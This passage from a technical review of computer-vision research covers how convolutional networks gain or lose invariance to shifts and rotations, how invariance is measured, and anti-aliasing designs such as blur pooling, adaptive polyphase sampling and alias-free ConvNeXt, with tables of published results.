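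Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, trained a network with a single 5 × 5 filter, zero padding and global max pooling to tell whether the same image patch was in the top left or bottom right corner. It did so perfectly. In deeper networks, each final feature depends on a large part of the image, so the image border can affect features much farther away. A ResNet-18 could still tell the two locations apart after a 128-pixel black border was added on every side, which is wider than the distance from any pixel in an ordinary 224 × 224 image to its nearest edge.

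Networks trained only to recognise objects also pick up position information. In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) froze two ImageNet networks and trained a small readout to turn their features into a map that brightens steadily from left to right. The target map was the same for every picture, so the picture's content was of little help in predicting it. The correlation between the predicted and correct maps was 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, compared with 0.01 for a readout that received only the picture. On plain white images, the two networks' correlations rose to 0.87 and 0.99.

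Removing the zero padding from VGG16 lowered its correlation from 0.74 to 0.38. This suggests that padding is a major source of the position information, though removing it from a network trained with it may also disrupt the features in other ways. Position was easier to read from deep layers than from early ones, with correlations of 0.66 for the last block of VGG16 and 0.10 for the first.

A network may contain position information without using it to choose a label. Kayhan and van Gemert tested this with pictures of a red block beside a green one. The network had to classify each picture by which block was on the left, but in training, one class always appeared near the top and the other near the bottom. A second test set swapped these positions.

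| Border treatment | Accuracy, same positions | Accuracy, swapped positions |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Full convolution adds enough zeros around the image for every filter weight to pass over every pixel, including those at the edge. With ordinary zero padding, the network relied on vertical position and misclassified most of the swapped pictures.

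The result without padding seems to conflict with the later *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), which found that networks can't encode position without padding. The two experiments probably measure different things. Without padding, each feature depends only on the pixels beneath it, so it contains no information about its position. But filters pass over pixels near the edge fewer times, so an object there can produce fewer features or none, which changes the global maximum.

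The border effect on labels appears to be modest for photographs. Kayhan and van Gemert trained residual networks on 200 ImageNet classes and compared the predicted labels for pairs of random diagonal shifts of up to 64 pixels. Full convolution raised the share of matching labels from 86.4 to 88.4 per cent for ResNet-18 and from 90.8 to 91.7 per cent for ResNet-101, so most of the inconsistency remained.

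### Why rotation is a separate problem

Convolution isn't equivariant to rotation, even without striding or border effects. For example, a filter made of three 1s stacked vertically gives responses of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 as it slides over a vertical line of three bright pixels with the value 1. If the line turns by 90°, the filter gives nine responses of 1. Both sets add up to 9, but after a ReLU with a threshold of 2, the sum is 1 for the vertical line and 0 for the horizontal one.

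Cohen and Welling show that convolving a rotated image with a filter gives the same result as rotating the filter the opposite way, convolving the original image with it, and then rotating the output. The original filter's output therefore rotates with the image, for every image, only if rotating the filter leaves it unchanged. Most useful filters, such as edge detectors, don't have this symmetry.

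One remedy is to include rotated copies of each filter. Cohen and Welling built networks with copies at all four quarter turns. On MNIST digits rotated at random, their network had an error rate of 2.3 per cent, compared with 5.0 per cent for an ordinary network of about the same size. However, the exact guarantee covers only quarter turns, not smaller rotations such as 5°.

For some filters, the responses of a few rotated copies are enough to calculate the response at any angle. Simoncelli and colleagues describe this as shiftability in orientation. For example, a filter that measures how quickly brightness changes in one direction needs only two copies, at 0° and 90°. Its response at an angle θ is cos θ times the first copy's response plus sin θ times the second's, so at 30° the weights are about 0.87 and 0.5. Standard training doesn't give a network's filters this property.

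The pixel grid also complicates rotation. A quarter turn moves every pixel exactly onto another pixel, but angles between quarter turns require interpolation. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* tested a layer designed for sixteen evenly spaced angles and found that it was exactly equivariant at quarter turns but only approximately equivariant at 22.5°. A square grid can also hold finer detail along its diagonals than along its rows, so rotating a picture by 45° can turn diagonal detail into horizontal detail too fine for the grid.

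Karras and colleagues measured equivariance to shifts and rotations separately in an image-generating network. They scored it in decibels, where every 10 extra decibels mean a tenfold reduction in squared error. Changes designed mainly to remove aliasing raised the shift score from 16 to 63, but the rotation score only from 11 to 13. The rotation score reached 40 after they switched to filters that look the same at every angle.

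## How geometric invariance is measured

Researchers use several kinds of score to measure invariance, and the choice can change which of two models looks better.

### Scores based on labels

Write f(x) for the label that a classifier gives to picture x, y for the correct label, and S for the set of allowed transformations. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The three most common scores are

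consistency = average of 1[f(t(x)) = f(x)] over pictures x and random t from S

random accuracy = average of 1[f(t(x)) = y] over pictures x and random t from S

worst-case accuracy = average over pictures x of the minimum of 1[f(t(x)) = y] over all t in S

The minimum is 1 only if the classifier is right for every t.

Suppose three classifiers are tested on four pictures, of a cat, a dog, a ship and a truck. Each picture is shifted by −1, 0 or 1 pixel horizontally and by −1, 0 or 1 pixel vertically, which gives nine shifts. The table shows how many of the nine shifts each classifier gets right for each picture.

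| Classifier | Cat | Dog | Ship | Truck | Consistency | Random accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 94% | 94% | 50% |
| Always "cat" | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 25% | 25% |

Model A gives each picture the same label however it is moved, but it mislabels the ship and the truck. Model B labels all four unmoved pictures correctly but makes one mistake each on the ship and the truck when they are moved. A scores higher on consistency, B scores higher on random accuracy, and they tie on worst-case accuracy. A useless classifier that labels every picture "cat" would also have perfect consistency.

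Scores with the same name can be calculated differently. Shifman and Weiss compare each moved picture with the unmoved one, as in the formula above, whereas Kayhan and van Gemert compare two random shifts of the same picture. If model B always gives the moved ship either the correct label or one particular wrong one, two independent shifts of the ship get the same label with probability (8/9)² + (1/9)², or 80 per cent. The second method therefore lowers the model's consistency across the ship and the truck from 94 to 90 per cent.

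Shifman and Weiss also report "adversarial robustness", the share of pictures whose predicted label stays the same under every allowed shift. This measure doesn't depend on whether the label is correct, so model A would score 100 per cent and model B 50. Michaeli and Soudry use the similar term "adversarial accuracy" for worst-case accuracy, on which the two models score the same.

If a classifier is perfectly consistent over a set S of transformations, its random and worst-case accuracy both equal its ordinary accuracy. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* reports two methods that reach 100 per cent consistency on CIFAR-10, so they can be compared only on accuracy.

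### The smallest change that alters the label

Worst-case accuracy requires fixed limits on the angle and shift. Manitest, the method of Fawzi and Frossard, has no such limits. Its score for a picture I is

minimum of d(τ) / ‖I‖ over all transformations τ that change the label

Here ‖I‖ is the Euclidean norm of the image's pixel values, and d(τ) measures how much the image's appearance changes along the shortest path from the original to the transformed version. A classifier's score is the average over many images.

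A simple pixel distance wouldn't work well because it can stay the same as a shift gets larger. In a row of zeros with one pixel of value 1, the pixel distance is √2 whether that pixel moves one place or five. With bilinear interpolation, the path length grows by √2 per place, to 7.07 for five places. The score is the path length divided by ‖I‖, which is 1 here, so it is also 7.07. For a bar of ten such pixels, the path is equally long, but ‖I‖ is √10, so the score is 2.24.

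The unit is therefore a multiple of the image's own norm rather than pixels or degrees. This puts rotations and shifts on one scale but makes scores hard to compare between datasets. Fawzi and Frossard found generally much lower scores on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST and suggested that invariance is harder to achieve on CIFAR-10. Part of the difference may come from the unit. Smooth areas of a photograph change little when they move but still add to the norm, so the same shift tends to have a smaller measured size in a photograph than in an image of a thin white digit.

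To find the minimum, Manitest lays a grid over the parameters, with steps of half a pixel for translation, 9° for rotation and 0.1 for scale. It visits the grid points in order of increasing path length and stops at the first one where the label changes. Because the rotation steps are 9°, the search may miss a 4° rotation that fools the classifier and report a larger minimum.

The table gives average scores on MNIST. A higher score means the classifier is more invariant. The scattering classifier uses fixed filters designed to be stable under small movements.

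| Classifier | Test error | Shifts | Rotation and scaling | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 8.4% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Nonlinear support vector machine | 1.4% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Scattering classifier | 0.8% | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

Accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring invariance directly. The last two classifiers have almost the same error rate, but the scattering classifier tolerates larger shifts. On CIFAR-10, adding a third layer to a two-layer network greatly raised its invariance score but lowered its error only from 25.0 to 22.7 per cent.

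ManiFool, the gradient-based method of Kanbak and colleagues, measures robustness in the same unit. It estimates the path length by moving in a straight line through the transformation parameters and adding up the changes in the image. It tends to overstate robustness slightly, but with four parameters its average on MNIST was 1.26, almost the same as Manitest's 1.25.

Kanbak and colleagues applied ManiFool to 5,000 ImageNet pictures. Deeper networks were more invariant within both the VGG and ResNet families. Depth did not reliably predict invariance across families, since ResNet-18 was less invariant than the shallower VGG-16. They also measured the distance at which half of all random transformations change the label. This distance correlated with the minimum distance but ranked the networks slightly differently.

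Both methods detect any change of label, whether or not the label was correct, so the classifier that always answers "cat" would again appear perfectly robust. *CNS-Bench* (2025) applies a related approach to gradual changes of style, such as a photograph becoming more like a cartoon, and compares the distribution of the points at which models fail.

### Measures on internal features

Many systems use a network's features for tasks other than its original classification task, so stable labels may not be enough. Shifman and Weiss test the features through image retrieval. For each test picture, they use the network's features to find the most similar of 1,300 other pictures in the same class. They then shift the test picture and check whether the search returns the same match.

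For ResNet-50, a random one-pixel crop shift changed the nearest neighbour for 24 per cent of pictures, and the most damaging one changed it for 54 per cent. Both figures are about four times the rates for label changes. But the nearest-neighbour score depends on the comparison set. The neighbour could never change if the set held only one picture, whereas among 1,300 pictures of the same class the two best matches may be so close that a tiny change in the features can swap them.

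Neither the label nor the nearest neighbour can show whether the features moved in step with the picture. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, tested this directly. If φ(x) is the list of features at some layer and g is a transformation, they look for a single linear map M that works for every picture:

φ(g(x)) ≈ M φ(x)

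They tested AlexNet, an early ImageNet network with five convolutional layers. They transformed each picture, used a fitted map to undo the effect on the features at one layer, and passed the result through the remaining layers. Without this correction, a quarter turn raised the network's error from 43 to 75 per cent. The table shows the error with the correction and the share of feature maps that were approximately invariant, meaning that each map could replace its transformed version with little loss of accuracy.

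| Layer | Error after correcting a quarter turn | Invariant to a quarter turn | Invariant to rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 44% | 99% |
| 2 | 46% | 11% | 27% |
| 3 | 47% | 31% | 77% |
| 4 | 49% | 26% | 98% |
| 5 | 53% | 22% | 98% |

The early layers were almost perfectly equivariant to a quarter turn, but few of the later feature maps were invariant to it. The early layers still contained the information, so most of the loss in accuracy came from later layers not recognising the rotated pattern. Lenc and Vedaldi found that intermediate angles, which need interpolation, were slightly harder to correct.

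*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) scores equivariance and invariance separately, without fitting a map for each transformation. It searches the feature maps for patterns across positions that match before and after the picture moves. A good match gives a high equivariance score, but the invariance score is high only if the matching patterns also stay in the same positions.

One experiment tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with rotations of up to 15°, shifts of up to 5 per cent and scaling of up to 10 per cent. Equivariance was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth, while invariance rose from about 0.11 to 0.34. Azulay and Weiss, by contrast, found that readouts changed their labels more often when they used deeper features. Neither result refutes the other, because a feature score averages over many patterns, while a small difference between two classes can change a label. The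 two experiments also used very different transformations.

### The Lie derivative

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measure what happens at the very start of a movement. Let Tₜ move the picture by an amount t, and let Uₜ be the movement that the output should make in response. The Lie derivative of a network f is

Lf(x) = d/dt [Uₜ⁻¹ f(Tₜ x)] at t = 0

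For a feature map, Uₜ⁻¹ moves the map back before the comparison. Class scores have no position and should stay the same, so for them the Lie derivative is simply their rate of change. The local equivariance error is

LEE = average over pictures x of ‖Lf(x)‖² / number of outputs

If a network's two outputs change at rates of 0.3 and −0.1 per pixel, its error on that picture is (0.09 + 0.01)/2 = 0.05. The error depends on the scale of the outputs, so doubling every class score would quadruple it without changing any predicted label.

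The measure's main advantage is that it can be split by layer. For a layer h followed by the rest of the network f, the chain rule gives

L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + df · (Lh)(x)

where df describes how strongly f responds to small changes in its input. A layer's contribution is thus the error it creates, multiplied by the amount by which later layers amplify or reduce it. Contributions from different layers can cancel, so their sizes need not add up to the total.

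Using 100 ImageNet pictures, Gruver and colleagues found that much of the error in convolutional networks came from downsampling and nonlinear functions. In vision transformers, cutting the picture into patches contributed most. ResNet-50's layers contributed nearly the same shares of the error for rotation and scaling as for shifts, which suggests a common cause. Gruver and colleagues argue that the cause is aliasing, and they prove how much error it creates. For a horizontal shift, each wave in the picture adds an amount proportional to

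energy × (apparent frequency − true frequency)²

For example, eight samples across a picture can't distinguish a wave of 5 cycles from one of 3 cycles travelling the other way, so the 5-cycle wave has an apparent frequency of −3. Shifting the samples to the right then has the same effect as moving the original wave to the left by three-fifths of the distance. The squared difference between the true and apparent frequencies is 64, whereas a wave with a frequency low enough for the grid to capture contributes nothing.

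Gruver and colleagues also compared 410 pretrained classifiers. More accurate models had lower translation error, and convolutional networks and transformers of equal accuracy did not differ significantly in this error. Within the model families examined, models with more parameters had lower error. More training data and better training methods also lowered it, often more than blurring before subsampling did.

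These comparisons use finished models, so they don't isolate the effect of size as well as a controlled experiment would. Confidence could also explain part of the correlation if the outputs are probabilities, because a very confident model's probabilities barely change when its class scores change a little. The error was higher on test images than on training images, and higher still on medical images unlike either, so a model with low error on ImageNet may have higher error on unfamiliar images.

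The Lie derivative describes only infinitesimal movements, but Gruver and colleagues saw similar trends with shifts of up to 10 pixels. A more serious weakness is that the researcher has to specify how the features should move. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* tested a version of LEE on networks that process sets of points. A provably rotation-equivariant network had an error of 1.00 and an untrained network scored 0.25, although a lower error is supposed to indicate greater equivariance. The equivariant network's features did not transform in the specified way, while the untrained network had a low error because it hardly responded to its input.

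The paper's alternative uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between pictures before and after they move. If two pictures have similar features, their rotated versions should too, however the features are arranged. Among the same networks, the equivariant one ranked first by CKA and the untrained one last. But CKA can miss a loss of equivariance. When subsampling raised a network's equivariance error by 62 per cent, CKA stayed at about 0.999, because aliasing had changed every feature slightly but left the similarities between pictures almost unchanged.

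### What else changes a score

Interpolation can alter an image before it reaches the network. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* checks for this by computing the score on raw pixels, without a network. On small digit images, 1 − CKA was exactly zero at quarter turns and averaged 0.00012 at other angles. A network designed for sixteen angles averaged 0.00037 at those other angles, but both figures fell to zero on a finer pixel grid, so the apparent failure was a sampling artefact. The same check would be useful for any score based on features.

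Measured invariance also depends on which shifts are tested. In a toy experiment in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, accuracy peaked whenever the shift was a multiple of the pooling size, so testing only even shifts would make a network that pools in windows of two look more invariant than it is. Michaeli and Soudry tested a small transformer built to be exactly invariant to whole-pixel cyclic shifts. Its consistency was 100 per cent on those shifts but 87.5 per cent on half-pixel ones.

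Gruver and colleagues argue that whole-pixel shifts don't reveal any aliasing. This is true of aliasing from a nonlinear function at full resolution, but whole-pixel shifts do reveal aliasing caused by stride, as in Zhang's example of a row of eight values.

Allowing a wider range of transformations makes every search a harder test. For ResNet-50, the nearest neighbour stayed the same for 46 per cent of pictures when the adversary was limited to one-pixel shifts, but for only 10 per cent when nine-pixel shifts were allowed. The treatment of image borders can affect results as much as the range does, as Azulay and Weiss's tests with crops and black borders showed.

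The choice of interpolation, border handling and shift range can reverse how models rank. The plain ViT lost the most accuracy under Michaeli and Soudry's crop shifts, but beat several other transformers under bilinear shifts of up to one pixel. All three choices differed between the two tests, so the reversal can't be attributed to any one of them.

Moving an image can also change the correct answer. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tests vision-language models on shifted, cropped and rotated pictures, and notes that a rotation can change the right answer to a question about where things are. Counting every changed answer as an error would then mark some correct answers as wrong.

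Two published scores are comparable only if both reports give the following details:

- the formula, including whether the score compares a moved picture with the correct label, the unmoved picture or another random movement
- the range of angles and shifts, the spacing or number of samples, and whether one movement applies to a whole batch
- the interpolation rule, the border treatment and the order of cropping and resizing
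- the pictures tested, and whether the score leaves out those that the model got wrong before they moved
- for a feature score, the layer, any normalisation, the comparison set and the assumed movement of the features
- ordinary accuracy on the same pictures, which exposes a classifier that is consistent but useless

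## Experiments with anti-aliased and shift-consistent networks

Several research groups have redesigned classifiers so that small shifts change their predictions less often or, under certain conditions, never. They have mostly targeted stride and nonlinear functions, which according to sampling theory are the two main causes of lost shift invariance.

### Removing subsampling

The most direct remedy is to use a stride of one in every layer. Azulay and Weiss trained two small AlexNet-style networks on CIFAR-10, one with subsampling and one without, and both were about 80 per cent accurate. The predictions of the network without subsampling did not change when an image was shifted by one pixel, even for images shrunk to sizes absent from its training data and placed on a black background. That accuracy is low for CIFAR-10, so the experiment doesn't show whether a stronger network could also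 work without subsampling.

The larger obstacle is the amount of computation required. A network without stride has to apply every filter at every position, with the weights spread further apart to cover the same area. According to Zhang, this multiplies the computation in a VGG network by 4 in the second block of convolutions, 16 in the third, 64 in the fourth and 256 in the fifth.

The invariance proof also requires a global average at the end, but VGG16 has separate weights for each position in its final feature maps. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (April 2026) tested alternatives on 160 ImageNet classes with shifts of up to 50 pixels. The test pictures were taken from a mosaic of repeated copies, so the shifts were cyclic. Replacing the large final layers with a global average and one small layer reduced the average accuracy loss from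 9 points to 6, and the number of trainable weights from 5.2 million to 82,000. Also averaging the maps after every pooling layer reduced the loss to 5 points.

That last version was less accurate on centred pictures. Adding its average loss back to its average accuracy gives about 69 per cent, compared with 73 for the original network and 72 for the version with a single average. All versions kept their pooling layers, and on enlarged MNIST digits the remaining losses formed regular bands across the range of shifts, a sign of aliasing. ResNets already end in a global average, so this change would help them little.

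### Blurring before subsampling

Zhang keeps the stride but blurs each feature map before subsampling it. A max-pooling layer with a stride of two becomes three steps: take the maximum at every position, blur the result, and keep every second value. The table shows these steps for the row of eight values from the earlier max-pooling example and for its shifted copy, with blur weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ and cyclic borders.

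| Step | Original row | Row shifted left |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 |
| Maximum at every position | 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 |
| Blur | .5 .75 1 .75 .5 .75 1 .75 | .75 1 .75 .5 .75 1 .75 .5 |
| Keep every second value | .5 1 .5 1 | .75 .75 .75 .75 |

Without the blur, the outputs would be 0 1 0 1 and 1 1 1 1. With the blur, the outputs are closer together and each adds up to 3. For a convolution with a stride of two, the layer computes the convolution at every position, applies ReLU, and then blurs and subsamples.

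Zhang retrained several ImageNet networks with this change. The results below are for a blur five pixels wide. Consistency is how often a network predicts the same class for two randomly shifted crops of the same picture.

| Network | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, blurred | Consistency, ordinary | Consistency, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 71.6% | 72.3% | 88.5% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.7% | 71.4% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
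| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 77.0% | 89.2% | 91.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 75.0% | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.9% | 72.5% | 86.5% | 87.8% |

Accuracy rose in every case, which is surprising because blurring discards detail. Zhang suggests that blurring usefully constrains what the network learns. Consistency improved modestly, and on ResNet-50 blurring removed about a fifth of the disagreements between predictions for shifted copies of an image.

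The effect was larger on CIFAR-10, where Zhang used cyclic shifts and a VGG network. With a blur seven pixels wide and no shifted pictures in training, consistency rose from 88.1 to 98.1 per cent, and accuracy on randomly shifted pictures rose from 87.4 to 93.0. When training included shifted pictures, the blur still raised consistency, from 96.6 to 98.8 per cent, but accuracy fell from 93.8 to 93.2. In a search for the worst shift, the blurred network trained without shifted pictures did better than the ordinary network trained with them. The blur and the extra maximum operations added at most 12.3 per cent to the running time.

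Zhang also let training adjust the blur weights. Accuracy stayed about the same, but consistency fell from 98.4 to 97.3 per cent for the five-pixel blur. The training objective rewards correct labels but does not directly reward keeping a good anti-aliasing filter.

Azulay and Weiss tested three of these blurred ImageNet networks with their own one-pixel protocols and found only a small improvement. For shrunken photographs on a black background, about 15 per cent of answers still changed. Under the crop protocol, the networks were stable on typical pictures, but their answers still had up to a 20 per cent chance of changing on the least typical ones. Azulay and Weiss attribute the remaining changes to the nonlinear functions, which add new fine detail after each blur. Another possible source is the first strided convolution, which Zhang left unblurred in the ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet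 models to save computation.

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that the position of the blur matters too. In a strided convolution, they blur and subsample before applying ReLU, so the fine detail ReLU creates stays available to later filters until the next subsampling step. They also add filters only where a network can't learn its own, such as the 1 × 1 shortcut connections in residual networks. Extra filters elsewhere worsened performance.

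Their design beat Zhang's on ordinary and unfamiliar pictures and used fewer, smaller filters. Combined with stronger data augmentation, it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet to 78.8 per cent and improved its results on all 15 types of image corruption in a standard test. These results mainly concern accuracy, so they don't establish that this filter placement also keeps labels steadier under small shifts.

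### Choosing the grid from the image

Blurring makes the values a layer keeps before and after a shift more similar. Adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), which Chaman and Dokmanić introduced in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, makes them identical for whole-pixel cyclic shifts.

With a stride of two, a layer can keep the values at either the even positions (0, 2, 4, 6) or the odd ones. An ordinary layer always keeps the even ones. APS compares the two sets and keeps the one with the larger sum of squares, shown in brackets below.

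| Shift to the right | Row | Even positions | Odd positions | APS keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 0 5 1 0 2 4 1 | 3 5 0 4 (50) | 0 1 2 1 (6) | 3 5 0 4 |
| One place | 1 3 0 5 1 0 2 4 | 1 0 1 2 (6) | 3 5 0 4 (50) | 3 5 0 4 |
| Two places | 4 1 3 0 5 1 0 2 | 4 3 5 0 (50) | 1 0 1 2 (6) | 4 3 5 0 |

After a shift of one place, the ordinary layer's output changes from 3 5 0 4 to 1 0 1 2, and its sum falls from 12 to 4. The APS output sums to 12 in all three rows. The sums remain equal across rows after ReLU, because its inputs are the same numbers each time, though possibly in different places.

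A feature map has two dimensions, so a stride of s gives s² possible grids, or four for a stride of two. All the feature maps in a layer must use the same grid, and so must the shortcut connection around the layer in a residual network.

In the table, shifting the input by one place leaves the APS output where it was, and shifting it by a second place moves the output by one. *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021) explains that APS is therefore not equivariant in the usual sense. This makes no difference to a classifier that ends in a global average.

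Chaman and Dokmanić compared versions of ResNet-18 under cyclic shifts of up to 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and up to 32 pixels on ImageNet. They trained every version without shifted images.

| Subsampling | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 consistency | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.0% | 90.9% | 64.9% | 80.4% |
| Blur, five pixels wide | 94.3% | 98.2% | 66.9% | 87.9% |
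| APS | 94.0% | 100% | 67.1% | 100% |
| APS with the same blur | 94.5% | 100% | 67.5% | 99.98% |

The missing 0.02 per cent corresponds to ten images for which two grids tied. APS networks are perfectly consistent even before training, and they stay so on unfamiliar pictures. When Chaman and Dokmanić turned the CIFAR-10 test pictures upside down, consistency stayed at 100 per cent with APS but fell to 89.2 per cent with blurring alone and to 84.9 per cent for an ordinary network trained on shifted pictures. Accuracy on the upside-down pictures was below 50 per cent for all three networks, so APS often gave the same wrong answer at every position.

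The accuracy advantage largely disappears when training includes random shifts. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary ResNet-18 reached 94.3 per cent, compared with 94.6 per cent for the version with APS and a light blur. The ordinary ResNet-50 did slightly better than its modified version, with 94.8 per cent against 94.4.

APS also takes time to compare the grids, which increased the time to classify one picture with ResNet-18 from 8.15 to 11.88 milliseconds. The guarantee fails if a feature map has an odd width or height, because the grid then doesn't line up with itself where the edges meet. On CIFAR-10 pictures cropped to 30 × 30, which produce such maps, consistency with APS was 98.1 per cent.

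Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, let the network learn which grid to keep instead of always keeping the one with the largest values. A small network with a stride of one and a global average scores each candidate grid, and the layer keeps the candidate with the highest score. A cyclic shift may reorder or move the candidates but doesn't change their scores, so the layer still keeps the same one. Choosing a single candidate would block the gradient during training, so the layer starts with a random weighted mixture of the candidates and gradually approaches a single choice.

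The learned rule also gave 100 per cent consistency under cyclic shifts. Its ImageNet accuracy with ResNet-18 was 67.4 per cent, only 0.3 points above APS, though the lead grew to almost a point when both used a light blur. The learned rule clearly differed from APS, which always picks the grid with the largest norm. On ImageNet, it picked that grid only 20.6 per cent of the time, less than the 25 per cent expected from a random choice among four. With ResNet-101, the learned rule took 83.6 milliseconds to process a batch of 32 pictures, compared with 77.7 for APS and 68.7 for blurring alone.

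### Alias-free networks and sub-pixel shifts

APS relies on finding the same numbers on a different grid. After a half-pixel shift, interpolation produces numbers that were on none of the original grids, so the guarantee no longer applies. Michaeli and colleagues designed AFC to cover these shifts as well. They started from ConvNeXt and changed every layer that causes aliasing.

AFC replaces the usual nonlinear function with a polynomial, a₀ + a₁x + a₂x², whose coefficients are learned in training. If B is the highest frequency that the feature map's grid can represent, squaring can create frequencies up to 2B, so the layer first moves the map to a finer grid. A grid 1.5 times as fine is enough, because it can represent frequencies up to 1.5B, and anything between 1.5B and 2B appears as a frequency between B and 1.5B. A filter then removes everything above B, including this aliased part,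 and the layer returns to the original grid. For a polynomial of degree d, the grid must be (d + 1)/2 times as fine.

The table shows ImageNet results as Michaeli and colleagues added each change to the ones before it. All the networks use cyclic borders.

| Change | Accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | Consistency, half-pixel shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ConvNeXt | 82.1% | 94.8% | 92.0% |
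| Polynomial | 81.8% | 95.1% | 92.7% |
| Ideal blur before subsampling | 79.0% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Extra nonlinear function before the first blur | 81.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Alias-free normalisation | 80.7% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Finer grid for the polynomials | 81.0% | 100% | 100% |

The blur initially lowered accuracy by almost 3 points. ConvNeXt subsamples before its first nonlinear function, so blurring there has the same effect as blurring the input picture. Putting a nonlinear function before the blur recovered most of the lost accuracy. Changing the normalisation also lowered accuracy. ConvNeXt rescales the values at each position separately, which causes aliasing, while AFC rescales a whole layer by one number. Consistency stayed near 97 per cent until the last change removed the remaining aliasing.

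Michaeli and colleagues then searched for the worst cyclic shift of each image. One search covered whole-pixel shifts of up to 31 pixels in each direction, another covered about the same range in half-pixel steps, and the third covered fractional shifts of up to one pixel.

| Network | Unshifted | Whole pixels | Half pixels | Up to one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 82.1% | 76.6% | 73.7% | 77.8% |
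| ConvNeXt with APS | 82.1% | 82.1% | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| AFC | 81.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |

APS protected completely against whole-pixel shifts, without AFC's loss of accuracy on unshifted images. But when images shifted by a fraction of a pixel, the worst-case accuracy of APS was lower than the original network's, which is an important weakness for images from a moving camera.

The difference grew when the images contained noise, blur or other corruption. With the most severe corruption, fractional shifts reduced the other networks' remaining accuracy by as much as 23 per cent but did not reduce AFC's.

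AFC is slower to train and run, however. Training took 418 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 84 for ConvNeXt and 93 for the APS version. Classifying a picture took 9.16 milliseconds instead of 1.39. Michaeli and colleagues expect that specialised code for the change of grid would reduce this gap, since similar code made training about ten times faster in earlier work on image generation.

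### Cyclic guarantees and crop shifts

The 100 per cent figures for APS, the learned rule and AFC depend on cyclic shifts. AFC's figure also depends on ideal interpolation, which reconstructs the picture from its frequencies. When Michaeli and colleagues used bilinear interpolation and black margins instead, AFC was no longer perfectly invariant, but its worst-case accuracy was still more than 4 points above the other networks' in the finest search.

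Crop shifts are a harder test. No design can guarantee the right label for all of them, since the object may leave the frame, but the guarantees fail even when the object stays in view. Shifman and Weiss searched for the most damaging crop shift of each image and compared AFC with an ordinary ConvNeXt.

| Network | Same label, 1 pixel | Same label, 9 pixels | Same nearest neighbour, 1 pixel | Same nearest neighbour, 9 pixels |
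|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 89.8% | 75.2% | 59.2% | 21.2% |
| AFC | 97.3% | 87.7% | 89.8% | 55.0% |

AFC did much better on every measure, so removing aliasing helps with realistic shifts too. But the share of pictures whose nearest neighbour could change still rose from about 10 per cent for one-pixel shifts to 45 per cent for nine-pixel shifts. AFC was also less accurate than ConvNeXt-T in this test, at 74.9 per cent against 78.3 per cent.

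Chaman and Dokmanić point out that each layer can amplify the small difference at the edge and carry it further into the image. The redesigned layers may make this worse. If two grids have almost the same norm, new border pixels can change which norm is larger, and APS then keeps a different set of values across the entire map. AFC's ideal filter calculates each value from the whole feature map, so a change at the edge affects every position at least slightly.

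Grid selection has almost no advantage over blurring outside the cyclic setting. Chaman and Dokmanić repeated their CIFAR-10 test with zero padding in the networks and shifts that exposed a black border. ResNet-18's consistency was 95.1 per cent with either APS or the five-pixel blur, compared with 90.8 for the ordinary network. For ImageNet crop shifts on ResNet-50, Rojas-Gomez and colleagues report 91.4 per cent consistency for the learned rule combined with a blur and 90.9 for the blur alone.

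Cyclic guarantees are still useful for some kinds of images. Moving an object across a uniform background looks the same as a cyclic shift, provided the object stays in the frame. Michaeli and colleagues give retinal photographs as an example. Turning a 360° panoramic camera horizontally also produces a true cyclic shift.

### Rotation-equivariant networks

Methods that make networks more stable under shifts help little or not at all with rotation. Blurring helped most clearly. When Zhang added it to ResNet-50, the share of successive frames with different labels fell from 6.8 to 5.7 per cent on short sequences in which a picture gradually rotates, and from 4.9 to 3.8 per cent on sequences in which it gradually shifts. The global averages in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* did not help with rotation. All the versions of VGG16 lost accuracy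 steadily as the angle rose to 20°, and the version that was most stable under shifts had the lowest accuracy under rotation.

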